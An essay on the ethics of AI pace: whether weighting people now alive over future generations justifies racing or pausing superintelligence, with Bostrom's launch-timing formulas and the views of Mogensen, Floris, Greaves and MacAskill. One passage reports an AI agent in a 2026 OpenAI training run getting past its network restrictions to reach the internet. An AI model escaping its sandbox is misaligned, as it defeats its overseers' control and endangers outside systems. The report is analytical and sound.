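# How Far Favouring People Now Alive Can Justify Speeding Up or Slowing Down AI

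## The choice about the pace of AI and the people it affects

The pace of AI is the speed at which people build and release more capable AI systems. It raises a moral problem because faster AI could save a very large number of lives but could also end all of them. About 62 million people die each year, most of them from disease and ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being, could cure those diseases and restore old bodies to youthful health. If he is right, during every year of waiting people will die whom the technology would have saved. But a superintelligence built in haste might kill everyone, which would also prevent any later generations from existing.

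The harm from delaying AI falls almost entirely on people who are alive now. A treatment for ageing that arrives in 2032 may save a woman who is now eighty, but one that arrives in 2045 probably won't. Those thirteen years make almost no difference to someone born in 2150, because the treatment will have existed long before then either way. That person needs humanity to have survived. Both people are exposed to catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. So if decision-makers may give the eighty-year-old extra weight, the case for slowing down gets weaker.

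People now alive could lose from either speeding AI up or slowing it down, so favouring them does not remove the trade-off. There are about 8.3 billion of them, so one percentage point of catastrophe risk means about 83 million expected deaths, as many as now occur in sixteen months. For someone who cared only about people now alive, a sixteen-month delay that lowered the risk by one point would therefore roughly break even in lives, even if AI-developed medicine would have prevented every death during the delay.

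Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease can take a large risk in surgery, or live with a small daily risk until the disease kills him. The comparison is fair for people now alive, who will all die of something if medicine stays as it is, but it leaves out future generations, who would never exist if superintelligence ended the human race. Bostrom acknowledges that his model counts only people now alive, and it often favours accepting even a high risk of catastrophe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Taken literally, Altman's standard would forbid superintelligence, since nobody can bring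 the risk to zero. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is, but two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree this widely if one counted only the living and the other counted everyone who might ever live.

### Four decisions about pace

Racing means trying to develop advanced AI sooner than one otherwise would, usually to beat a rival and with less time for safety tests. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He cited the American lead over China, not medicine. A country can refuse to slow down and still go at the default pace, though keeping a lead may well require going faster.

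The default pace of AI is whatever investment and competition produce when nobody deliberately speeds it up or slows it down. A government that could slow AI but leaves it alone has still made a choice, even if it doesn't look like one, and is responsible for the resulting risks and benefits.

A developer can also build a system and then hold it back for testing, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". OpenAI did this on a small scale in September 2026, when it postponed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A pause before release may leave some of the danger in place, because a company can keep a model from the public while its staff use it every day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external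 deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

The last option is a long ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as an almost certain disaster, want nations to prohibit advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom points out that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. For someone who is forty now, an eighty-year ban would be almost the same as a permanent one, but it would leave later generations the benefits of AI, and perhaps a safer version of it.

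Two events in 2026 show that AI companies already face these decisions. On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and some days later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Training restarted on 1 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. They did not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

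Neither event closely matches an option on the menu. The September pause interrupted training, well before any release, and the November proposal would produce a series of conditional pauses of unknown length. It is also unclear what harm the September pause did to anyone. Condon dates the decision to 25 September, six days before training restarted. About a million people died worldwide in that time, but their deaths count against the pause only if it delayed future cures, and nobody knows whether it did. Other companies could keep training in the meantime. The "real competitive cost" that OpenAI described was to OpenAI.

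OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman made their proposal, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mentions the search for treatments among the benefits, so the company does not present itself as an opponent of speed. The dispute is over deliberately postponing the building or deployment of more capable AI, for anywhere from months to decades. Most people who argue about such delays want the medical benefits and also fear a catastrophe.

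### What it means to favour someone

Impartiality means giving equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. A triage nurse acts impartially when she sees the sickest patient before her own cousin, who has a sprained wrist. Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight because of their relationship to the person acting. The same nurse shows partiality when, off duty, she spends the evening helping her son with his homework although the boy next door is further behind. Hardly anyone thinks she does wrong in either case, which suggests that the role in which a person acts may matter.

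Philosophers sort the reasons behind such choices by whether they depend on who is acting. An agent-neutral reason is the same for everyone. If a child is choking in a restaurant, every diner has a reason to help. An agent-relative reason differs from person to person. If you have promised to collect a friend from the airport, you have a reason to drive there that a stranger lacks.

Favouring one person over another does not require ranking the other lower. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen illustrates this with his own marriage in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* (2019), a talk on how much weight to give the future. He cares more about his wife than about any other person, but he does not believe that she has a higher moral status (what everyone owes a being for its own sake). His reason for favouring her is agent-relative, so he does not expect strangers to put her welfare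 above other people's.

"The living come first" can be taken in either of these ways. As an agent-neutral claim, it would commit people in the year 2300 to agreeing that their ancestors of 2026 simply counted for more than they do. That is hard to believe; few readers will accept that they themselves matter less than the contemporaries of Napoleon did. As an agent-relative claim it is much milder. We may favour our contemporaries, and the people of 2300 may favour theirs. (Person-affecting views, on which creating happy people is not in itself a gain, reach a similar place without any favouritism.)

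Agent-relative reasons can permit an act or require it. A prerogative permits someone to give their own interests and projects more weight than they have impartially, without requiring it. An amateur cellist may spend her savings on a better instrument even when a hospital charity would do more good with the money, but she may also give it all to the charity. An associative duty is a duty owed to someone because of a shared relationship, such as family or citizenship. A son who never visits his ailing father fails him in a way that neighbours who never visit do not.

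Mogensen describes common-sense morality as holding that parents are "permitted and/or required" to be strongly partial to their children. Whether partiality is permitted or required matters a great deal for the pace of AI. If an AI researcher whose father has Alzheimer's disease has only a prerogative to favour him, she may continue her work for his sake or stop for the sake of people who do not exist yet. If she has an associative duty to favour him, stopping might wrong him.

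### Who gains, who loses and who decides

Existing people are human beings alive at the time of the decision. Future people are human beings not yet conceived, whose existence or identity may depend on that decision. Pregnancies already under way fall between the two groups but are too few to change the calculations.

The third group is AI systems. Bostrom leaves digital minds with moral status out of his analysis, along with aliens and theology, as "arcane" considerations, though he thinks such considerations are relevant and important. Decisions about pace affect how many AI systems there will be, and when. But weighing their interests requires first judging whether they have any, a question that doesn't arise for a child born in 2100. A person can put existing people ahead of future people while holding them all equal in moral status, since they are beings of the same kind. Putting humans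 ahead of AI systems may reflect partiality, or it may only reflect doubt that AI systems have interests at all.

The pace of AI depends on decisions by individuals, such as an engineer choosing an employer or a voter choosing a candidate; by officials and governments, who write laws, fund research and sign treaties; and by the companies that train the models. These groups do not act separately, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing through collective action among AI companies combined with government intervention. Mogensen, whose main example is climate policy, distinguishes what you or I should do from what a particular country should do, and both from what "the world community now" should do. The answers can differ because agent-relative reasons vary with the agent.

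Decision-makers also usually favour particular groups. People favour their family and friends, governments their citizens, and companies their shareholders and customers. None of these groups is the same as existing people, so these preferences do not by themselves justify favouring all existing people and only them. Favouring Americans, for example, gives an American official no reason to prefer a living Kenyan to one born in 2100, and may give some reason to prefer an unborn American to both. Mogensen makes a similar point about climate policy. Most citizens of rich countries are as unrelated to the poor of other countries now as to the poor of those countries later, so kinship gives them no reason to put the present poor first.

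### Whether to favour the living, and by how much

Even if there is such a ground, it does not settle how much more the living may count, and the amount can be absurd even where the permission is plausible. Mogensen illustrates this with the rate of pure time preference, which some economists use to count well-being for less only because it comes later. William Nordhaus, a leading economist of climate change, uses 1.5% a year. Over 500 years, this modest-looking rate compounds to a factor of 1.015⁵⁰⁰, or about 1,710, so one benefit to a person now would outweigh 1,710 equal benefits to people living then.

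Mogensen rejects family feeling as a justification for such a ratio. He borrows a constraint from the philosopher Derek Parfit that we should not count our own distant descendants for less than complete strangers who are alive today. Anyone who accepts the ratio on grounds of kinship must therefore also value one living relative above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks takes "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". One can agree with him and still think that parents may put their children first.

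The partiality weight is the number of equal benefits to future people needed to outweigh one such benefit to an existing person. An impartial decision-maker uses a weight of 1. Suppose a delay would lead to the deaths of 10 million existing people but give a billion future people benefits of the same size. At a weight of 1, the delay is clearly right. At a weight of 20, it is still right, because the losses count as 200 million against a billion. The delay becomes wrong only if the weight is above 100. Two people could therefore agree that the living come first but disagree about the delay, if one used a weight of 20 and the other a weight of 200.

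There are also cases where the weight given to existing people makes no difference. If a delay lowers catastrophe risk enough to save more existing people than die because of it, and future people also gain, then the delay is better whether existing people get a weight of 1 or a million.

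## Three different grounds for putting existing people first

Suppose a government can release a medical AI tomorrow that would cure 200 million living people who will otherwise die of their illnesses, but that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Releasing it is the better bet for people now alive, with about 83 million expected deaths instead of 200 million. But it is a terrible bet for future people. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses an estimate of 100 trillion future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species. A 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of a trillion lives.

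Someone who would release the AI anyway might think that people who never exist lose nothing, or that future people have weaker rights than living people. Or she might think that future people matter just as much, but that she has closer ties to the living. In an argument about AI, she would probably express any of these beliefs as "people alive today come first". But the beliefs have different weaknesses and don't always lead to the same decision.

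### People who never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Derek Parfit's formula, "what is bad must be bad for someone", and the philosopher Jan Narveson's quip about being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The best argument for the view is that someone who never exists is not a victim. A couple who decide against children may disappoint their own parents, but there is no child they have let down. If AI killed everyone, the 8.3 billion people now alive would lose the rest of their lives, but the 100 trillion who might have lived later would lose nothing, because they would never exist.

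The main alternative, which judges outcomes by total well-being regardless of who enjoys it, also has an ugly consequence. It implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers reply that it isn't repugnant, or that nearly every theory of population leads to some version of it.

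Greaves and MacAskill agree that on such a view early extinction is in itself "at worst neutral". The government should therefore release the medical AI. It should still refuse if the risk were 2.5%, because the expected deaths among people now alive would then be about 208 million.

Person-affecting views have trouble explaining why it is wrong to create a miserable life. Most people think it wrong to conceive a child who will live for two years in constant agony, but not wrong to decline to conceive a happy one. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. Person-affecting views easily explain the second judgement, usually by saying that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, since someone who never exists has no level of well-being to compare. But by the same reasoning, existing cannot be worse for someone either, so conceiving the child in agony is not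 bad for that child. Defenders can say that existence can be worse than non-existence but never better, though they then have to explain why the comparison works in only one direction.

A further difficulty is that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a small delay in conception would have produced someone else. Few people alive today would have been born if nobody had invented the railway. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, living slightly better for two centuries but leaving its distant descendants much worse off. Conservation would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those descendants would never have existed without the depletion. If their lives are still worth living, the depletion was not worse for any of them. This non-identity problem also applies to AI, because a technology that changes how everyone works and travels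 will change who is born. A hasty release that left humanity poor and powerless for a million years might then not be worse for anyone born after the first few decades.

Some philosophers respond with a "wide" person-affecting view, which pairs people in one possible future with people in another, even if they are different individuals, and compares each pair's lives. On this view, depletion is bad but extinction is still neutral. Greaves and MacAskill point out that many disasters involving superintelligence would leave a large population living in bad conditions rather than cause extinction. On a wide view, that matters about as much as it does on a view that simply adds up well-being. So a person-affecting view may excuse the risk that AI kills everyone but not the risk that it permanently disempowers humanity.

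The philosopher Tomi Francis argues against both versions without assuming that more happiness is better. His example starts with a hundred people whose lives rate 40 on a scale where 0 is neutral. We could raise them to 41 and add ten billion new people, also at 41. That seems better, since everyone already here gains and the newcomers have good lives. We could then return the original hundred to 40 and raise the newcomers to 100. That seems better again, because a hundred people lose a little and ten billion gain a great deal. If both steps are improvements, so is the whole change, which only adds ten billion happy people. A defender can answer that the first step stops being an improvement once the second is available, because the newcomers could have had so much more. But it is hard to see leaving them at 41 as much of an injustice when everyone else is at 41 too.

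One can accept Francis's conclusion and still deny that anyone has to create happy people. Southan's *Summary* of *Staking our future*, a paper by Andreas Mogensen, describes a woman called Hiroko who can have no child, a mildly happy child or a different, gloriously happy child. She will be equally content whichever she chooses. It seems permissible for her to have no child rather than the gloriously happy one, and to have the mildly happy child rather than none. Mogensen infers that she may also have the mildly happy child rather than the gloriously happy one, even though that outcome is worse. He relies on a distinction between reasons that justify an act and reasons that require it. Saving a stranger at huge risk to yourself can justify breaking an important promise, though nobody could have demanded the rescue. The well-being of the far future might likewise justify large sacrifices,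 perhaps even at the expense of people now alive, without requiring any. The government could then either release the medical AI or hold it back without doing wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill think that arguments of this kind imply too much. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will alter who those people are. If their well-being created no obligations, governments would have little duty to limit the damage, which is very hard to accept. But this objection is about how well future people live, and one can think that governments must protect whoever is alive in 2200 while doubting that they must ensure that anyone is alive then. For extinction, Mogensen's permission is more plausible than the claim that losing all future people would be no loss.

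### Weaker rights for future people

Another ground for putting existing people first is what people owe one another. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us, but that these are weaker than the rights of people alive now.

Floris holds that having moral status means having rights, so someone who ignores them wrongs you in particular. Two people can both have status without having it equally. If Tom and Elena are on a sinking boat and a rescuer can take only one, both have a right to rescue, but that alone would not stop the rescuer from putting Tom first. The rescuer ought to toss a coin because Tom and Elena have equal status.

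Floris next argues that we can wrong people who do not exist yet. Suppose the present generation spends money on trivial comforts instead of preventing terrible climate damage two thousand years from now, and a later generation happens to repair the damage. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged the distant people, because it ignored their claims when it acted. The obvious objection is that nobody can have a claim before they exist. He answers that we can respect the wishes of dead people for their sake, though they no longer exist. He calls future people "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. Following the philosopher Rahul Kumar, he also holds that we can owe something to whoever turns out to live then, even though we can't know which individuals they will be.

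The argument so far gives future people moral status, but on a different basis from ours. A living human being has rights as a person, and a future one has rights as an expected person. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters. Floris argues that when one thing is valuable for the sake of another, the second is more valuable, just as teaching children in a poor district is worth more than having the opportunity to teach them. He concludes that living people have the higher status now, though a child born in 2150 will have the same status then that we have today.

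When equally weighty interests conflict, Floris would therefore put the living first. He would use the climate money to feed people who have long gone without enough to eat, if their interest really were equal to that of future people. But when the living would gain only trivial comforts, future people's rights take priority.

Floris takes this to refute strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill's thesis that nothing about our actions now matters more than their effects on the far future, which begins about a century from now. More precisely, they claim that in today's most important decisions, the best options are all close to the best for the far future and do much more good then than in the near future. They argue both that these options have the most value and that we ought to choose them. Floris still accepts a moderate longtermism, on which improving the far future is one key moral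 priority among others.

The step from derived value to lower status is the weakest part of Floris's argument. An opportunity to teach is worth less than teaching because the teaching may never happen, and the difference shrinks as success becomes more certain. If humanity survives, there will almost certainly be people in 2150. Suppose a leaking waste dump will poison one child, either this year or in 2150, depending on where we put it. Under Floris's principle, we should spare the child who is alive now, even though the other child will be just as much a person when the poison reaches her.

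The number of future people is also a problem for Floris. A hundred trillion future lives is about 12,000 for every person now alive. If higher status simply multiplied the weight of a person's interests, even a tenfold difference would not refute strong longtermism. To refute it, Floris must also claim that weaker rights cannot add up to outweigh stronger ones, however many people hold them. Some philosophers believe this, but he does not argue for it.

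With that claim added, Floris's view favours releasing the medical AI. He gives future people rights to a sustainable environment and to sufficient resources, but it is unclear whether an expected person could also have a right to come into existence. If not, extinction violates no such right. Even if they could, their interest in living is presumably no weightier than the patient's, and the patient comes first. Floris also leaves open whether an expected person's status rises with their probability of existing. If it does, his view perversely implies that the more likely a policy is to end humanity, the weaker the claims of the people whose existence it would prevent.

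### Equal status and closer ties

Many philosophers think that favouring people because of when they live is discrimination. The political philosopher Simon Caney argues in *Climate change, intergenerational equity and the social discount rate* (2014) that someone's date of birth does not make her more deserving or her needs more pressing, so it is the wrong kind of property to give anyone "extra or reduced moral status". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* mentions a dissenter, Avner de-Shalit, who argues that we have special obligations to people near us in time because we share communities with them.

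Caney's point refutes the view that people born in 2150 count for less simply because of when they are born. It does not apply to person-affecting views, which deny only that it is a loss if a person never exists. Floris would say that it does not apply to his view either, since he ranks people by whether they are already persons and not by date. That defence is a little weak, because the expected persons in his theory are exactly the people who come later.

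Mogensen thinks Caney's argument fails even if Caney is right about moral status. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, he uses his marriage as a counterexample. He cares most about his wife, but he doesn't think anyone else has a lower moral status. So even if the time at which a person lives does not lower her status, it doesn't follow that we are wrong to care less about her. Caney overlooks agent-relative reasons, which can justify giving someone less weight without any claim about her moral status.

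The reply is correct, but it only answers an objection. A marriage is a relationship, with a shared history and promises, and it is far from obvious that being alive at the same time is one. A teacher in Lima and a nurse in Oslo who never meet have hardly more to do with each other than either has with someone born in 2150. Mogensen himself appeals to family ties, which weaken from one generation to the next.

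Even with partiality, the losses of future people count, so their size matters. Releasing the medical AI prevents 117 million deaths among the living but loses a trillion future lives, both in expectation. If each of those lives counts as a loss equal to a death today before any partiality, release is better only if the government gives living people more than about 8,500 times the weight of future people. Someone who gave them twenty or a hundred times the weight would still withhold the AI. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some plausible accounts of partiality give contemporaries extra weight, but doubt that it is enough to undermine longtermism.

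### Changing the benefit and the decision-maker

The disagreement becomes sharper when the living have little to gain. Suppose the AI only removes wrinkles. It cannot harm anyone now alive, but there is a 1% chance that it will make everyone born after 2100 infertile, so that humanity dies out comfortably some time after 2200. On a narrow person-affecting view, the government may go ahead, because the policy benefits some people, and the last generation would have lives worth living and would not have existed without it. Floris could object that a future person's claim to exist outweighs anyone's interest in smoother skin, but only if future people have such a claim. Someone who is merely partial to the living must refuse, unless she gives removing their wrinkles more weight than a trillion lives.

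A visitor from another planet who had to decide about the cure would have no ties to anyone on Earth, past, present or future. If a missing person is not a victim, that is as true for the visitor as for us. If living people have stronger rights than expected persons, the visitor must respect that difference too. (Floris's ranking changes with time, since today's expected persons will be tomorrow's persons, but on any given day it is the same for everybody.) But partiality gives the visitor no reason to prefer the patients, because it depends on a relationship between the person who acts and the people affected, and the visitor has none.

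The same thing happens among people when the ties are narrower than being alive at the same time. A mother whose daughter is one of the 200 million patients has a reason to want the AI released that a man with a healthy family lacks. If Floris is right about rights, or if a person-affecting view is true, at most one of them can be right about whether the living come first. But if the mother's case rests on partiality, she may press for release and he may oppose it without either being mistaken. Because the girl is not the official's daughter, an official who has to decide for both of them cannot simply act on the mother's reason.

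## What follows for timing if only existing people count

Few people think that only those now alive matter, but this view shows the most that favouring the living could justify.

Bostrom works out the pure view in his 2026 paper, counting only the length and quality of existing people's lives. He does not endorse it. When readers criticised the paper online, he described the view as a possible part of a better theory.

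### Whether to launch at all

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

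Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years with a launch and 40 years without one. Launching gives the longer expected life if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If each year after the launch counted double because life was twice as good, the two thresholds would rise to about 98.6% and 66.7%.

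Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A reader of the paper pointed out that the same arithmetic would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes.

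The reply is fair, but it also shows that the 97% threshold settles little, because the useful question is how long to wait. Someone who could launch at a risk of 90% today or 10% in ten years would be foolish to launch today, even though 90% is below the threshold.

### How long to wait

To decide whether to wait one more year before launching, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the yearly rate after it, and p the catastrophe risk of launching now. Suppose safety research lowers p at a rate of r a year.

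Waiting costs lives. A fraction m₀ of people will die during the year, and each of them loses a chance of (1 − p) at a life of 1/m₁ years. But waiting also lowers the risk by about r × p, which is worth r × p/m₁ years to each person, and people get to live through the year itself. So waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p/m₁ + 1 > m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives

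p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The rule is to wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when the risk reaches it. Bostrom gets the same result in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximises expected life-years. From a starting risk of p₀, the best waiting time is (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], which is how long the risk takes to fall from p₀ to the threshold. If safety never improves, r is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, the 97% given earlier.

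Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years people have left, and m₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The threshold is then (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or about 19%. If the starting risk is 5%, launching at once is best. The best wait is eight months if the starting risk is 20%, a little over nine years if it is 50%, and almost sixteen years if it is 99%.

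Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launching AI. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, because nearly everyone now alive would die before waiting lowered the risk much. The best wait is about 14 years if the risk falls by 1% or 10% a year, and under two years if it falls by 90% a year, because the work is soon done.

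### The real death rate

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% would mean about 207 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the population. Using that rate in the formula gives a threshold of (0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.0075 + 0.105), or about 6%. The best wait then rises from eight months to eleven years if the starting risk is 20%, and from nine years to twenty if it is 50%.

The difference is large in life-years too. Launching now at a 20% risk gives people an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting eleven years would lower that to about 1,000 at the death rate Bostrom uses, but raise it to about 1,220 at the real rate.

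Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% matches the average time people have left, which is about 40 years. But his model makes everyone equally likely to die each year, whatever their age. To get an average of 40 years that way, a tenth of the population has to die in about the first four years, whereas most real deaths come much later, when people are old. A constant rate of 0.75% is wrong in the opposite direction, because it would give people another 133 years on average. No constant rate can match both the number of people who die this year and the average number of years people have left.

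Ageing doesn't affect the 97%, because the choice between now and never depends only on the average number of years people have left. But the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so the current death rate is the right one to use there. The rule for waiting still holds if m₀ changes from year to year, provided that medicine after the launch makes old people as healthy as young ones. The threshold starts at about 6% and rises as people now alive get older. The death rate of the whole world rises more slowly because babies keep being born, but they don't count if only existing people do. If the rate among people now alive had reached 1%, the threshold would be about 8%, and a starting risk of 20% would fall to that level in a little under nine years. So ageing shortens the eleven-year wait, but leaves it far longer than eight months.

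Delay would matter more if the new medicine could stop ageing but not reverse it, because every year of delay would leave the survivors permanently older. Neither version of the calculation includes this harm.

An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), has the same structure but is about maximising the survival of humanity rather than of individuals. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety equals the background extinction rate, which is the yearly risk that something other than superintelligence ends humanity. If that rate were 0.1%, and safety research again removed a tenth of the risk each year, we should wait until the risk was about 1%. Individuals die at a much higher rate than species go extinct, so counting only individual lives makes waiting look worse.

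### Impatience and a better life

People often care less about benefits that come later. With a rate of pure time preference of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice the value of the life people already expect, instead of 35 times. Discounting later benefits therefore favours a later launch. Bostrom finds that, with a starting risk of 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. With higher risks and very slow safety research, his model gives waits of up to 825 years, so long that nobody now alive would live to see the launch.

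A better life after the launch has little effect on its own, because 1,400 years is already so much more than 40. But it matters a lot if people are also impatient, because they care most about the next few decades and a delay means spending more of them in the worse world before the launch. Bostrom points out that discounting, which otherwise favours waiting, then favours speed. The table applies his formulas to both death rates, again assuming that safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

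| What counts | Launch threshold at a 2.5% death rate | Launch threshold at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 19% | 6% |
| Length of life, discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 5% |
| Life after launch twice as good, no discounting | 19% | 6% |
| Life after launch twice as good, discounted at 3% a year | 25% | 15% |

So the real death rate doesn't always make a large difference. Someone who expects AI to make life much better, and wants that soon, has a reason for speed that doesn't depend on how many people die each year. That reason has a limit, because a very good future is also worth making sure of. At Bostrom's death rate and a discount rate of 3%, the threshold can't exceed 34%, however good life would be after the launch.

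### Caution about years and caution about money

Few people would accept a coin toss between living twice as long and dying immediately. One explanation is that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Studies in health economics suggest that the value of a lifespan rises roughly with its length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85, and Bostrom uses 0.74. A second 40 years is then worth about two-thirds as much as the first. If future years are also discounted and life becomes twice as good, this diminishing value raises the best wait from nothing to about a year for a starting risk of 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50%.

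Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change the overall picture. But an exponent of 0.74 represents only mild risk aversion. Someone with that exponent would still toss the coin if heads made their life a little over two and a half times as long, and many people would refuse.

The economist Charles Jones gets a very different result when the benefit from AI is money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

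A small example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's income. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as 10% more income outweighs a 1% risk of losing everything, which is true until a year of life is worth ten times a year's income. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra income. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before (economists call this a relative risk aversion of 1), the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, and the total risk by then is 33%. If relative risk aversion is 2, so that extra income loses its value faster, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

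Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years without raising incomes, accepting a one-off extinction risk below 50% would still raise life expectancy. So Jones and Bostrom don't really contradict each other. A cautious person who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should accept very little risk, and much of the case for accepting more depends on whether AI can cure ageing.

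### The old against the young

The best launch date differs among people now alive. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch, so m₀ − m₁ is about zero and so is her threshold. If she cares only about the length of her own life, she should wait as long as safety is improving, probably until middle age. An 80-year-old man with a 5% chance of dying within the year should launch once the risk falls to 32%. For a man with cancer and an even chance of surviving the year, the threshold is 87%. If the risk today were 20%, both men would want to launch now, while she would want to wait.

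Old people account for most deaths, so most people have a death rate below the average of 0.75%. If everyone voted purely for a longer life, the majority would therefore want to wait longer than someone with the average death rate would. But quality of life matters too. Bostrom points out that people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

That gives an argument for speed to prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But it isn't obvious whether the old or the young are worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left, while a 20-year-old has had few so far. Bostrom rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available.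 Their claims seem equal, which suggests that what matters is the total length of a life. By that measure, he thinks, the worst off in rich countries are people of about eighty, because the young can expect decades of medical progress. (High infant mortality makes the answer less clear in poor countries.)

However, Bostrom compares the lives people would have without superintelligence. If a launch went wrong, the 80-year-old would have had eighty years and the 20-year-old only twenty. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out should give that a lot of weight, which is a reason to wait.

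Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. This would make the best delay considerably longer, since the old would have little to gain from AI arriving sooner, while the young would risk losing a normal lifespan. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether they would value another thousand years.

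The conflict is milder than these numbers imply, because people care about each other. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. Bostrom guesses that the two effects roughly cancel out. He worries more that if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never happen.

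### Pausing after the system exists

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after researchers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it to help with safety research. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years after that, and 2% from then on.

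If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods gives way to a slower one. So the model gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly, but the lengths of the pauses come from Bostrom's guesses about how long the fast learning will last. Substantial risk also remains after the pauses, with a 20% risk falling only to about 10% in 1.3 years.

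The same model favours getting to that stage sooner. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in ten years, and safety research would lower the risk by 5% a year in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. This is the basis for Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the only downside of speeding up in the model is losing the safety research of the skipped years. A real race might also make developers careless or leave them no time for the planned pause. The model also uses the 2.5% death rate, which exaggerates how many lives speed would save.

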